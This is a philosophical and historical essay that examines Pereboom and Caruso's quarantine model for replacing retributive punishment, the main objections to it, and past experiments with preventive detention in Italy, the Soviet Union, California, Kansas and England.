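Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso would stop punishing offenders and confine only those who are dangerous, for as long as the danger lasts, as health authorities do with people who carry a serious infection. A parole board that considers only whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend already works in much the same way. Pereboom proposed this in 2001, and Caruso has developed it since 2016. It is the most detailed answer sceptics have given to what should replace desert. In *How to Live Well without Free Will*, Caruso (2026) extends the case from the courts to private life, arguing that people would live better without the belief in free will and could still keep love, friendship and morality.

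### From infection to crime

Caruso, in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, sets out Pereboom's argument roughly as follows.

1. Offenders are not responsible for their crimes in the sense that would make them deserve to suffer.
2. Many people who carry dangerous diseases are not responsible in any sense for having caught them.
3. The state may still quarantine them when necessary, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
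4. For the same reason, the state may confine a dangerous offender who does not deserve it.

Few people would reject the third claim, which is the argument's main strength. Doctors isolate someone with Ebola without first asking whether he was careless.

Caruso's *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior* explains why Pereboom does not defend confinement by its overall benefits to society. A familiar worry is that a policy of pure deterrence could justify savage penalties or framing the innocent, and Pereboom also objects that it harms some people to benefit others. He doubts that punishment improves adults morally, because most adult offenders already know the moral rules and are harder to change than children. Self-defence has narrower limits, since someone fighting off an attacker may use only as much force as he needs, and only against the attacker.

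Under the quarantine model, the state must choose the mildest measure that will protect the public, a rule Caruso calls the principle of least infringement. For some minor crimes, monitoring might be enough. Caruso compares driving through a stop sign to having a common cold, which puts other people at some risk but does not justify quarantine, though he would allow a modest fine for the driver. He would end the death penalty and solitary confinement in American "supermax" prisons, where people spend 23 hours a day or more alone in a cell. Confined offenders would lose only their liberty. They would keep the vote, their health care and contact with their families, and the state would owe them treatment, as it does the patients it isolates.

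One weakness of the comparison with disease is that Ebola can spread whatever its carrier decides, whereas a robber has to decide to rob. Michael Corrado, who also denies free will but has long criticised the quarantine model, points out that we do not quarantine people with HIV, because they can avoid passing it on. In *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model* (2021), a set of replies to critics, Caruso agrees about HIV and says he thinks people who can control the risk should keep their liberty unless they refuse to take precautions. His example of someone who refused is Mary Mallon ("Typhoid Mary"), a New York cook who carried typhoid without falling ill and kept working in kitchens.

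Most offenders are more like Mary Mallon, the typhoid carrier, than like a patient with Ebola, because they could have responded to reasons for not doing harm. Her case also shows a danger of quarantine, since the authorities kept her in isolation for the last 23 years of her life.

### Prevention first

Pereboom says that sceptics can readily support better schools and mental health care as ways to reduce crime. Caruso makes prevention the main job of the criminal justice system, just as public health authorities try to prevent epidemics and resort to quarantine only when prevention fails. He cites estimates that about 20% of American prisoners have a serious mental illness and that 30 to 60% have problems with drugs or alcohol. He says the state must also tackle poverty, racism, homelessness and child abuse as causes of crime. He bases his approach on a theory of justice under which everyone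 should have enough of six things: health, reasoning, self-determination, attachment to others, personal security and respect.

A man who robbed a shop might never have done so if he had received treatment for his addiction a year earlier. That is a good reason to offer treatment, but it has little to do with free will, since someone who thinks the robber deserves three years in prison can also support preventive measures like this. The quarantine model is distinctive in how it deals with people who have already committed a crime.

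### Two offenders

Suppose a man of thirty has four convictions for violence. He had been drinking each time, and in the latest attack he fractured a stranger's skull. A court that sentences people according to what they deserve gives him five years in prison, and he is released after that whether or not he has stopped drinking.

On Caruso's model, he would go to a secure place where life was as close to normal as possible and get help with his drinking and temper. At regular intervals, the state would have to show that he was still too dangerous to release, with evidence such as violence in prison or credible threats. He might leave after eighteen months if the treatment worked, or stay far longer than five years if he kept attacking other prisoners. No judge could sentence him to more than about twenty years, but the state could then extend his confinement, one period at a time, if he remained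 a serious threat.

The difficult case is when he behaves well. If he cannot get alcohol in quarantine, a quiet year is weak evidence of how he would behave outside a pub. The state must let him go if it needs signs of recent aggression to hold him, but if his old convictions and a risk score are enough, good behaviour may not help him much.

The second offender is a real person, Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect whose wife and two children died when two aircraft collided over southern Germany in July 2002. In February 2004 he went to the home of Peter Nielsen, the air traffic controller who had been on duty, and stabbed him to death. Kaloyev had no criminal record. A Swiss court sentenced him to eight years, an appeal court shortened the term, and he went free in late 2007.

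Once Nielsen was dead, there was little reason to expect Kaloyev to kill again. If assessors had agreed, the state would have had no grounds under the quarantine model to hold him beyond the few weeks the assessment took. A court that sentences people according to what they deserve can make allowances for grief, as the Swiss appeal court did, but it would be very unlikely to reduce the sentence for an intentional killing to a few weeks.

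Caruso accepts this kind of result. He says it would be unjust to keep holding the rehabilitated killer in Shariff and colleagues' experiment after his two years of treatment. Kaloyev may not have needed treatment at all, so he could go home while a man who has never killed anyone spends ten years in quarantine.

### People who have done nothing

If self-defence justifies confining the robber, it is unclear why the state should wait for his equally dangerous younger brother to rob someone. Caruso sometimes answers that the right of self-defence does not extend to innocent people, because they are not a threat. McCormick (2023) finds this puzzling in *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*. We usually think it wrong to harm innocent people because they have done nothing to deserve it, but sceptics think nobody has done anything to deserve harm. If "innocent" only means "harmless",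 the brother may not be innocent.

Caruso has better reasons for leaving the brother alone. Liberty matters in itself, and governments would probably misuse a power to detain people who have committed no crime. Screening people for violent tendencies would be invasive, and current methods wrongly identify many people as dangerous. He therefore adopts a "presumption of harmlessness", which he takes from Jean Floud and Warren Young. It would protect people without convictions from preventive detention, just as the presumption of innocence protects them from punishment. He adds that many real signs of danger are already crimes. Someone who posts a video of his plans to attack a school has probably broken the law, so the state can act without detaining an innocent person.

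But Caruso allows exceptions. Suppose somebody secretly gives a man a drug that makes it virtually certain he will murder someone within a week. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for monitoring to work. Caruso would confine him for the week, and says the retributivists he has asked would do the same. Caruso and Pereboom have also discussed a harder case, in which a brain scan shows that a man will almost certainly commit rape and murder soon. Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, quotes Corrado's worry that anyone who accepts detention in such cases will accept it wherever predictions are reliable.

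Corrado would confine the drugged man too, but only because the drug takes away his ability to respond to reasons, as a severe mental illness can. Caruso replies that he can make the same distinction. He argues that if a person can respond to reasons, we should reason with him and respect his liberty to listen or not, since nobody can know in advance which reasons will persuade him.

Compatibilists use this ability to decide who is responsible, and Chloë Kennedy, another critic, suspects that Caruso's policy relies on a kind of control that his philosophy rejects. Caruso can answer that the ability matters to how the state should treat someone but does not make that person deserve to suffer. This answer is consistent, but it leaves him closer to the compatibilists than his denial of free will suggests. In the interview *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, the physicist Sean Carroll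 (2026) concluded that he and Caruso disagreed about some terms but disagreed little about the substance.

The brother's protection still depends partly on how bad the forecasts are. A cheap and accurate test would remove two of Caruso's reasons, leaving the value of liberty and the fear of misuse to set against a likely robbery. A retributivist would say that punishing the brother is wrong however accurate the test is. (A retributivist who also believes in preventive detention has the same problem as Caruso, as he points out.)

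### People who stay dangerous

Corrado also worries about offenders who never become safe. Under a fixed sentence, they know when the state must release them. In quarantine, he says, they make a "complete and unlimited surrender of autonomy to the state".

Caruso replies that fixed sentences have protected Americans very badly. One in seven prisoners in the United States is serving life or a term that amounts to life, and one accomplice in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing received 161 life sentences. He cites a report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, which found that 39% of American prisoners, about 576,000 people, were imprisoned with little benefit to public safety. According to the report, about 364,000 of them would do better with treatment, community service or probation, and the other 212,000 had already served long enough. Because people commit fewer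 crimes as they age, quarantine would also free most elderly prisoners.

These figures show that the United States could free a great many people if it confined only the dangerous. They do not show that quarantine is better than the fixed sentences of moderate length that Corrado wants. He defends a model that goes back to the eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria, in which the state may use force only against people who have broken a published law, and only in proportion to the harm they did, within limits the legislature set beforehand. Corrado thinks American prisons are nothing like this. Caruso compares his own model at its best with one of the harshest systems in the world.

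The limit of about twenty years also helps less than it seems to, because it binds the sentencing judge but not the officials who review the sentence later. They can keep confining anyone they still consider dangerous, but they must justify each extension, which makes the limit better than a life sentence without parole. But since the length of confinement depends on danger, a man who keeps getting into fights could in principle be confined as long as a murderer.

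Caruso asks what his critics would do differently with Anders Breivik, whose 21-year sentence Norway can extend by five years at a time. They would have to give him life without parole or let a parole board decide, and a parole board has much the same power to keep him in prison. This is a good reply about mass murderers but a weaker one about the man who got into fights, because a sentence based on what he did would end long before a parole board had to decide whether to hold him for life.

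Corrado's last objection is that reformers cannot choose the governments that will run their system. Caruso thinks it unfair to judge his model by what would happen if a government adopted only part of it, since any reform could be partly adopted. His example is the closure of American mental hospitals from the 1960s onwards. The government did not properly fund the community services that should have replaced them, and 3.5 million severely ill people now receive no treatment.

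The example supports Corrado at least as much as Caruso. Therapy, decent institutions and preventing poverty are expensive, whereas holding people longer in existing prisons requires little more than a change in the law. A government that adopted only the cheap part of the model would remove the limit that desert sets and put very little in its place, much as England did with its indefinite sentences for dangerous offenders.

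### How much proof the state needs

Caruso argues that it is wrong to punish people on the basis of an unproved theory of free will. In *Criminal Quarantine and the Burden of Proof*, Corrado (2019) replies to the sceptics that anyone who wants to quarantine all offenders must prove, to a similarly high standard, that no human being ever acts freely, and that nobody can prove this either. He suggests that we then compare the methods themselves, and he thinks those of punishment are morally better.

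Caruso could reply that quarantine does not depend on the claim that nobody is free, because people may defend themselves against an attacker whether or not he acts freely. That is true, but if offenders are free, they plausibly have a right to leave after a fixed term and decide for themselves whether to reoffend. Anyone who wants to hold them longer needs a reason to think they lack that right.

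The state would also have to prove that each person it confined was dangerous. Caruso recommends standard risk assessments, which he says are more accurate than the judgement of psychiatrists and parole boards. With the HCR-20, a widely used tool, assessors consider twenty factors in a person's history, present condition and future circumstances, then rate the risk as low, moderate or high.

Kennedy objects that ideas of harm and risk are as open to prejudice as ideas of desert. Caruso answers that retributivists must judge how serious the wrong was and how much punishment fits it, and that both are value judgements. He regards risk as largely a matter of fact, which researchers can learn to measure better.

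Caruso is right that researchers can check forecasts of violence against what happens, and that nobody can check judgements of desert this way. But someone still has to decide how much risk justifies confinement. Suppose three out of four men with a certain record will be violent again. If the state confines all four, it confines one who would not have been violent, and nobody knows which one. Doctors are in a better position with infections, because they can usually test patients and often know how long a disease stays infectious. Whether three in four is enough is a question of value, and Caruso concedes that it is hard to say in the abstract how likely and how serious a threat must be.

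The factors in the HCR-20 also include employment, relationships, living situation and traumatic experiences. Poor people and people who suffered abuse as children will tend to score worse on some of these. McCormick fears that Caruso's model could lead the state to confine people because of the same injustices that Caruso wants it to remove.

### Respect for victims and offenders

McCormick thinks Caruso has trouble respecting offenders and their victims at the same time. Caruso suggests neurofeedback, training based on recordings of a person's own brain activity, for prisoners with psychopathy. McCormick asks whether a prisoner could really refuse it if the alternative were lifelong confinement.

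To show the difficulty quarantine poses for victims, McCormick imagines a student, Aaliyah, whom a man called Brock sexually assaults after someone spikes her drink at a party. A court convicts him. Under quarantine, the state would have no grounds for confining him if the judge thought the trial had taught him his lesson. If he instead spent a year in a place like Bastøy, a Norwegian prison island with a beach and farm animals, he would return to the small college where he and Aaliyah study the same subject. McCormick thinks Aaliyah would probably be the one to change subjects or leave. This already happens to many victims, McCormick says, and they feel that their community does not value them.

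Caruso argues that victims are less punitive than politicians claim. In a 2016 American survey of more than 800 crime victims, six in ten preferred shorter sentences and more spending on prevention and rehabilitation over keeping people in prison for as long as possible. He adds that victims have no right to see an offender suffer if the suffering is unjustified.

But Aaliyah may support rehabilitation in general, with no wish to see Brock suffer, and still not want to sit in a seminar with him. A sceptic could support an order that he finish his degree somewhere else, which would restrict him much less than prison and undo some of the harm to her. This would answer part of McCormick's objection, but it would not reassure a victim who sees the length of a sentence as a measure of how seriously the court takes what happened to her, because under quarantine the length depends only on what the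 offender might do next.

### Deterrence

Kaloyev was overwhelmed by grief, and perhaps no law would have stopped him, but the prospect of going free matters more to people who plan. A man with no record who wants to kill his business partner, and has no other enemies, might expect assessors to judge him harmless afterwards. Saul Smilansky has argued that the quarantine model cannot deter such one-time offenders.

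Pereboom first replied that people who kill once are often disposed to violence, so most of them would not go free. He added that confining dangerous offenders also deters other people, without raising any further moral objection. He later accepted that this might not be enough, and would now allow fines and short prison terms to deter others. Caruso rejects these penalties because they go beyond self-defence and bring punishment back.

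Both positions have problems. Pereboom would give the man who killed his partner a short sentence partly to frighten other people, although he rejected deterrence theories for using one person in this way to benefit others. Caruso is more consistent, but he has to say that the killer should go free if he is harmless. Caruso could argue that anyone who would kill for money is dangerous because he might do it again when it suited him. That seems right about many planned murders, but it is less convincing about a carer who kills one hated relative after years of resentment. No country has tried the model, so nobody knows how many more killings there would be.

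### Smilansky's objection from compensation

Smilansky has another objection, which starts from the sceptics' own idea of fairness. If offenders do not deserve any hardship, and confinement is a serious hardship even in a humane institution, then a just state should compensate them by making their confinement extremely pleasant. Smilansky calls this "funishment" and compares the institutions to luxury hotels. The policy would defeat itself, because these institutions would be very expensive and deter nobody, so more people would commit crimes and the state would have to confine and compensate more of them.

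Caruso replies that Norway's prisons are much less harsh than American ones, and that Norway has less crime and reoffending. This is some evidence that decent conditions do not destroy deterrence. But Norway differs from the United States in many other ways, and its prisons are much less comfortable than luxury hotels.

A better reply is to deny that the state owes full compensation. People think a quarantined patient should have good care, and perhaps his lost wages, but few think he is also owed a holiday. If the right of self-defence allows some harm to a dangerous but blameless person without compensation, the spiral never starts. The sceptic must then explain why people who are dangerous only through bad luck should bear so much of the burden of keeping everyone else safe.

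### Corrado's alternative

Corrado thinks offenders should not have to bear the whole burden of their imprisonment, and would pay them for their time in prison. A government that takes land for a road pays the owner, who has done nothing wrong, and he thinks it should likewise pay for the liberty it takes. The payment is part of a scheme he calls correction, which Lemos describes. Prison terms would be short, harsh and fixed in advance, with longer ones for repeat offenders. The state could not detain a mentally competent adult who had neither broken a published law nor shown a clear intention to harm someone.

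Corrado wants prison to be harsh on purpose. He thinks harshness is essential to correction, as blows are to boxing, whereas a surgeon would avoid cutting a patient if she could cure him without it. The offender learns what will happen if he breaks the law again, and then goes free to decide for himself whether to change.

Under this scheme the man with four convictions would serve a longer term than last time and then leave, even if he was still dangerous. Kaloyev would serve a fixed term even though he was harmless. Corrado avoids the two results that make quarantine hardest to accept, but he does this by deliberately treating people harshly when he believes they do not deserve it. He says this treatment benefits them, and that informed, rational people would choose to live under such a system because it limits the power of the state. The payments make his scheme harder to defend, since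 any large enough to compensate people would weaken the threat of prison.

Lemos doubts that informed and rational people would choose correction over quarantine. Most of them will never commit a serious crime, so they run little risk of being quarantined. Those who were quarantined would live in comfort, and the harmless ones should get out quickly. Someone wrongly convicted would also get out early, whereas under correction he would serve a full, harsh term. Everybody would be safer, because dangerous offenders would not leave on a fixed date. To reduce the risk of abuse, Lemos would have health professionals, not agents of the state, decide who is dangerous.

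This calculation assumes comfortable institutions and quick, accurate assessors, and Corrado has no confidence that governments would provide them. It also leaves out how much the risk varies between people. The robber's younger brother is far more likely to end up in quarantine than most people who would vote for it. If they accept the policy because they expect others to be quarantined, their agreement does not make it fair to him.

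Lemos concludes that sceptics have no good way to secure the protections Corrado wants, and that this gives us some reason to live as if people had free will, although he admits that the evidence for it is insufficient. He would use desert mainly to limit punishment. But wanting these protections is not evidence that people have free will, and legislators can adopt them without believing that they do. They could require a conviction and set a maximum term for each crime simply because they do not trust governments with more power. They could also combine these limits with the prison conditions Caruso proposes, since distrust of government is not a reason to make prisons harsh.

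### When the protections conflict with safety

Under Caruso's rule for conflicts between liberty and safety, the state may restrict a person's liberty only in accordance with the right of self-defence, only because of the danger that he himself poses, and only by the least restrictive means.

The requirement that the danger come from the person himself is the strongest protection in the model. The state may not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, threaten an offender's family, or give the robber ten years as a warning to others, even if doing so would make the public safer. These protections do not depend on desert. The protection against cruel conditions is also fairly secure, because it depends on concern for prisoners' well-being, and cruelty rarely makes anyone safer. If a gang leader used his phone calls to order killings, this protection would let the state restrict only his calls.

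Dangerous people have much weaker protection. The principle of least infringement can rule out a harsh measure when a milder one would work, but it cannot rule out anything that safety requires. The twenty-year limit can be exceeded if the offender is still a serious threat, and the presumption of harmlessness can be overturned if the evidence is strong enough. A sentence limited by desert ends even if the offender is still dangerous, which leaves the public at risk, whereas quarantine would keep him confined. Caruso could add a limit that no forecast can override, but he would have to accept that some dangerous people would go free, and the right of self-defence gives him no reason to accept that.

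## When states detained people for danger instead of desert

Pereboom and Caruso rely on the right of self-defence to limit preventive detention. Long before they proposed the quarantine model, other writers had warned that a state that stops considering what an offender deserves will have no good way to decide when to release him. Several states have since detained people because they seemed dangerous or in need of treatment, so we can compare the warning with what happened.

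### The warning

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, first published in 1949, the novelist C. S. Lewis attacked the view that we should punish offenders only to cure them or to deter others. He thought a sentence could be just or unjust only because the offender did or did not deserve it, and that we judge a cure only by whether it works.

Lewis thought the practical result would be sentences with no fixed end. He had read a letter in a left-wing weekly whose author wanted the law to treat a certain crime as a disease, and who objected that offenders left prison and probably relapsed. "What he complained of was not the shutting up but the letting out," Lewis wrote. Under a system of cures, offenders leave when the experts treating them decide they are well, or when they have learned to fool the experts. Outsiders would also find it harder to object. Anyone can have an opinion about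 what a thief deserves, and eighteenth-century English juries refused to convict when the penalties were too savage, but only a specialist can say whether a treatment has worked. Lewis did not think well-meaning officials would make this safer, because "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end".

In 1968 the American philosopher Herbert Morris argued that people have a right to be punished. *The Right to Punishment*, Michael Green's 2007 class notes at Pomona College, summarises the argument. Morris compares a system of punishment, which responds to what people have chosen to do, with a system of therapy, which treats harmful behaviour as the product of causes and tries to prevent more of it. Officials in the therapy system have little reason to care who is guilty. Morris thinks only the system of punishment respects people's choices and so treats them as persons.

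A right to be punished sounds odd, since people can usually waive their rights, but no court lets a burglar waive his sentence. Morris replies that nobody can waive the right to be treated as a person. Green suggests a simpler version, in which choosing to commit a crime gives society a liberty to punish that it would otherwise lack. This would still protect the robber's younger brother, who has made no such choice. Green also doubts that respecting choices is the only way to treat someone as a person. Babies and people in comas are persons too, and we respond to them by caring for them.

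P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), described the attitude that such a system would encourage. If a man treads on your hand by accident, you stop resenting the injury but still regard him as a responsible adult. If he is severely deranged, you may stop seeing him as someone to resent at all and see him as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", which Strawson called the objective attitude. We can still feel pity and even some kinds of love for someone we see only in this way, but we cannot really reason or quarrel with them. Strawson added that we can take the same attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, sometimes as an aid to policy. An official can therefore manage people this way without doubting their free will.

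Shaw (2019), in *Justice without Moral Responsibility?*, defends the sceptics against Lewis and Strawson with the story of Timothy, a gentle man with severe learning disabilities. Another man with similar disabilities has committed a horrible act of violence and disappeared. To prevent a riot, the authorities frame Timothy and shut him in a secure hospital. This is clearly unjust, but desert cannot explain why, because nobody thinks that even the real attacker deserves punishment. Shaw argues that it is unjust because the authorities lied about Timothy and used him to deal with a threat that came from someone else, and that people have a right not to be treated like this whether or not they are responsible for their actions.

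Shaw's example shows that Lewis was wrong to think questions of justice disappear along with desert. But Timothy is harmless. If he were dangerous, his right to honest treatment would not determine when the hospital should release him, so Lewis's worry about letting people out remains.

### Ferri and social defence

Enrico Ferri, an Italian criminal lawyer, denied free will in the name of science a century before Libet's experiment. He believed psychology had shown that "the pretended free will is a purely subjective illusion" (Pifferi, 2020). Ferri belonged to the positive school of criminal law, whose members wanted to study criminals the way doctors study disease. In *Criminal Sociology*, Ferri (1905) wrote that the school looked for the causes of crime in the criminal and his surroundings to apply "the most effectual remedies".

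The positivists called their alternative to retribution "social defence". They held that people are answerable for their acts simply because they live in society, and that the state should respond to how dangerous an offender is, not how guilty. Ferri sorted offenders into five types (the insane, the born criminal, the habitual, the passionate and the occasional) and wanted a different kind of sanction for each. He wrote of isolating "infectious elements", an idea similar to the quarantine model. Like Caruso, he thought prevention mattered more than prisons, and he expected free trade and freedom to emigrate to reduce crimes caused by poverty. Others in the school were harsher, including Raffaele Garofalo, who wanted to execute born criminals.

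Early liberal critics included Francesco Carrara, the leading Italian defender of the older theory, who complained that a system based on usefulness makes a person "an instrument in the hands of society".

In response to this objection, Ferri and his allies wanted the law to define every measure in advance, judges rather than officials to impose the measures, and nobody to face a criminal sanction before committing a crime. The last limit fitted their theory badly because, as other positivists told Ferri, if a crime is only a symptom of a dangerous character, the state has no reason to wait for one. Caruso has the same difficulty in the case of the robber's younger brother.

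In 1919 the Italian minister of justice put Ferri in charge of a commission to reform the penal code. Its 1921 draft replaced fixed prison terms with detention of indefinite length, and listed the circumstances that should make a judge regard an offender as more or less dangerous. Parliament never enacted the draft. In 1930 Italy instead adopted a code by the Fascist justice minister Alfredo Rocco, which kept ordinary punishment for responsible offenders and added "security measures", such as detention in an institution, for dangerous ones.

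Ferri, once a socialist, praised the draft of Rocco's code for realising his school's ideas. Rocco said he had taken what was good from both schools. Historians still argue about how much the code owed to the positivists. Pifferi sees it as a compromise that grew out of forty years of international debate about preventive measures, and thinks those who see only continuity between Ferri and Fascism underestimate how much politics had changed. Denying free will was central to Ferri's theory, but Rocco's code did not depend on that denial, since the code still punished people for their guilt.

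The security measures remained in force after the regime fell. Judges could extend them at each review for as long as they considered the person dangerous, and some people with mental illnesses spent decades in judicial asylums after minor offences. In 2014 the Italian parliament passed a law that generally limited such detention to the maximum prison term for the offence.

### Social defence in the Soviet Union

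Russian lawyers were discussing the positivists' ideas before the 1917 revolution, and the new government put some of those ideas into law. In its 1919 guidelines on criminal law, it stated that punishment was not retribution for guilt, because the social order caused crime. Judges had to consider how dangerous the offender was and whether he belonged to the propertied classes. Legislation of 1924 replaced the word "punishment" with "measures of social defence".

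The 1922 penal code let courts exile people for up to three years if they were dangerous because of their criminal activity or their connections with criminals. In June 1923 the justice ministry explained that courts could do this even when the prosecution had failed to prove the charge. A person could therefore be exiled without a conviction, which is close to what the robber's younger brother has to fear from a system without desert.

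Some sentences also had no end date. In September 1919 a Moscow tribunal tried Oscar Wipper, who in 1913 had prosecuted a Jewish man, Mendel Beilis, on a false charge of ritual murder. Wipper had since become a civil servant on a local supply committee, which was ready to vouch for him. The prosecutor, Nikolai Krylenko, said that Wipper would go back to prosecuting revolutionaries if the White armies took the town where he worked, and asked for the death penalty. The tribunal imprisoned Wipper until the final establishment of communism.

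The Soviet code came closer than Rocco's to abolishing desert, and its results were closer to what Lewis feared. But denying free will mainly gave the Bolsheviks a way to describe detentions they had other reasons to carry out. They were fighting a civil war against people they saw as class enemies, and would probably not have released Wipper even if they had believed he had free will. Some Soviet jurists even argued that the theory of the dangerous person was foreign to Marxism.

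Later Soviet history also makes it hard to blame the theory. Soviet lawyers began to bring back guilt and punishment at the end of the 1920s, and the worst of Stalin's terror came later, in 1937 and 1938. Lewis imagined a government that would cure Christians in "Institutions for the Treatment of the Ideologically Unsound", and Soviet psychiatrists did something similar to political dissidents from the 1960s onwards. By then Soviet law punished most offenders for their guilt, but the authorities declared the dissidents insane.

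### Indeterminate sentences in California

California adopted indeterminate sentencing in 1917. A judge sent the offender to prison for the range set by law, which for some offences was one year to life, and a state board later decided how long he would actually serve. From 1944 that board was the Adult Authority, which looked for signs of reform. If the robber had held up his corner shop in Los Angeles with the same knife, he would probably have faced five years to life, and nobody in the courtroom could have told him when he would get out.

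The policy rested on faith in treatment. American prison reformers had called for sentences of this kind since 1870, when a congress in Cincinnati declared that prisons should reform criminals, not inflict vindictive suffering. Many of these reformers were religious and wanted prisoners to choose a better life, so they almost certainly believed in free will. By the 1950s California's prisons ran group counselling on a large scale. *The Quarantine Model and its Limits* (Lavazza, Levin and Farina, 2023) connects today's proposals with the psychiatrist Karl Menninger, who argued in 1968 that most criminals had treatable mental disorders. Courts still convicted people as responsible adults throughout this period.

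Critics on the left came to see the system much as Lewis had. *Struggle for Justice*, a 1971 report by the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker organisation), argued that treatment disguised punishment and gave officials unchecked power over prisoners, many of them poor or black. Prisoners knew that the board liked them to attend counselling, so the board could learn little from their attendance about whether they had changed. Conservatives, by contrast, complained that boards released dangerous men too soon.

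In 1974 the sociologist Robert Martinson published a summary of 231 studies of rehabilitation programmes and reported that, with few exceptions, they had made no appreciable difference to reoffending. This weakened the case for holding people until they were cured, which had depended on treatment working. Martinson withdrew part of his conclusion five years later, and researchers have since found that some programmes do work.

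California's highest court had meanwhile begun to limit the sentences on grounds of proportionality. In 1972 it freed John Lynch, who was serving one year to life for a second conviction for indecent exposure. In 1975 it freed a man named Rodriguez, who had spent 22 years in prison for a sexual offence against a child that involved no violence. It ruled that the board must set a maximum term for each prisoner according to the seriousness of his offence, and could not hold him longer because he still seemed dangerous. Lewis thought only desert could provide this kind of limit.

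The legislature abolished the system for most crimes in 1976. The new law gave judges a short list of fixed terms for each offence and declared that "the purpose of imprisonment for crime is punishment".

California's system is an imperfect test of Caruso's proposal because the state did not have to choose the mildest measure that would protect the public, and it held people in ordinary prisons. Under Caruso's rules, the state could not have kept Lynch locked up for years for exposing himself. But the reformers of 1917 had also promised something more humane than the prisons they inherited, and the board kept its power long after the public stopped being willing to pay for treatment.

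### Kansas v. Hendricks

States that abandoned indeterminate sentences also lost the power to hold a prisoner beyond his term because he was dangerous. In the 1990s some of them tried to regain that power for sex offenders. Washington was the first, in 1990, after a man with a long record of violence against children sexually mutilated a seven-year-old boy. Kansas followed in 1994, after a man on parole for rape murdered a student he worked with.

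The Kansas law allowed the state to confine someone after his sentence if he had a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that made him likely to commit further acts of sexual violence. The state had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, and a court had to review the case every year. The law set no maximum length of confinement.

Leroy Hendricks was the first person Kansas confined in this way. He had been molesting children since the 1950s and had served about ten years for his latest offences. At the hearing he agreed that he was a paedophile. He said that he could not control the urge under stress and that only his death would make certain he never molested a child again.

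In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld Hendricks's confinement by five votes to four. The Constitution forbids a state to punish a man twice for one crime, or to increase the penalty after he has committed it, so the case depended largely on whether the confinement was punishment. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, said it was not. He reasoned that Kansas was not seeking retribution, because it used the old convictions only as evidence of danger, and was not seeking deterrence, because people who cannot control themselves are unlikely to respond to a threat. The majority added that a state may confine dangerous people even if no treatment exists for their condition.

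Justice Breyer, in dissent, accepted that Kansas could confine people like Hendricks, but noted that the state had given him hardly any treatment and had waited until the end of his sentence to consider confining him further. If Kansas had wanted to treat him, it could have started ten years earlier. Breyer thought this showed that the confinement was punishment.

The decision relied heavily on findings of impaired control, because they took Hendricks outside the rule Morse describes, which protects dangerous people who are responsible for their actions. Five years later, in *Kansas v. Crane*, the court said that a state need not prove a total loss of control but must show "serious difficulty in controlling behavior". Otherwise, it reasoned, states could use civil confinement on any ordinary repeat offender.

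Kansas convicted Hendricks in 1984 as responsible for his acts, then confined him ten years later on the ground that he could not control them. These findings are hard to reconcile, though both could be true, since the law excuses only very severe incapacity and *Crane* allows confinement for less. But the state then benefits from both, because it can punish a man in full and afterwards detain him for having too little control.

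Fear of a particular kind of crime drove these laws, not scepticism about free will. The court's limit depends on distinguishing people who can control themselves from people who cannot. A sceptic can keep that distinction, as Caruso does when he separates people who respond to reasons from those who do not. Someone who believed brain research had shown that nobody is in control would have to give it up, and would then lose the only limit that stopped Kansas from detaining burglars in the same way.

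About twenty states now have such laws, and they hold several thousand people, often for a long time. By 2015, Minnesota's programme had taken in around 700 people over more than twenty years and had not fully discharged any of them.

### Imprisonment for Public Protection

England and Wales applied the same idea to a much wider range of offenders. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 created the sentence of Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP), which courts began to use in 2005. It covered more than 150 violent and sexual offences. A judge who thought an offender posed a significant risk of serious harm to the public set a minimum term, usually half the fixed sentence the crime would otherwise have earned. After serving it, the prisoner could leave only when the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. He then remained on licence for at least ten years,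 and the authorities could send him back to prison indefinitely if he broke its conditions.

Robbery was on the list. If a robber deserved three years, a judge who considered him dangerous could give him a minimum term of eighteen months and no release date. After parliament tightened the law in 2008, he would probably not have received that sentence, because it then generally required a minimum term of at least two years.

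Ministers had expected the sentence to add about 900 people to the prison population, but courts imposed it more than 8,700 times. The law at first required judges to assume an offender was dangerous if he had an earlier conviction for a listed offence, unless this would be unreasonable. Many minimum terms were short, and one was only 28 days.

Prisoners usually had to complete courses on matters such as anger or drug use to persuade the Parole Board that they were safe. The courses had too few places, so men were still waiting for them in prison after their minimum terms had ended. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of three of these men, whose minimum terms had been between nine months and two years. It held that a state that detains people until they are safe must give them a real opportunity to become safe, and that detaining them without one was arbitrary.

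Shaw could cite this ruling in support of the sceptics, because the court limited detention without relying on desert. But the limit concerned the prisons' neglect, so if they had offered every course on time, the judgment would not have required them to release a man who failed to convince the Parole Board.

Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. In mid-2025 about 2,400 of them were in prison. Fewer than 1,000 had never been released, and the rest had returned to prison after release. Nearly all of those never released had passed their minimum term, about two-thirds by more than ten years. At least 90 people had killed themselves in prison while serving the sentence.

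Uncertainty about release may make prisoners look more dangerous. Those who do not know whether they will ever get out are more likely to despair, harm themselves or take drugs, and a parole board may reasonably treat each of these as a reason to keep them in prison. Nobody has measured how much this has lengthened detention, but it is a problem for any system that uses behaviour in custody as evidence of future danger, including Caruso's.

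Lavazza and colleagues object to the quarantine model because nobody can reliably tell who is dangerous. The Parole Board had the same problem, and because it could release a prisoner only if satisfied that he was safe, any doubt kept him in prison. Caruso would instead make the state prove that a prisoner was still dangerous. That would probably have freed many IPP prisoners much earlier, and it is the strongest reason to think his model would do better.

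Fear of crime drove the policy, at a time of public alarm about offenders who had attacked children after leaving prison. The government also hoped that prison courses would make prisoners less dangerous, but nobody in charge doubted free will. The judge set the minimum term partly as the punishment the offender deserved. Any detention after that was for public protection, and desert did not limit how long it could last. A country can believe firmly in desert without using it to limit detention, so the belief alone is not enough to protect people from being held longer than they deserve.

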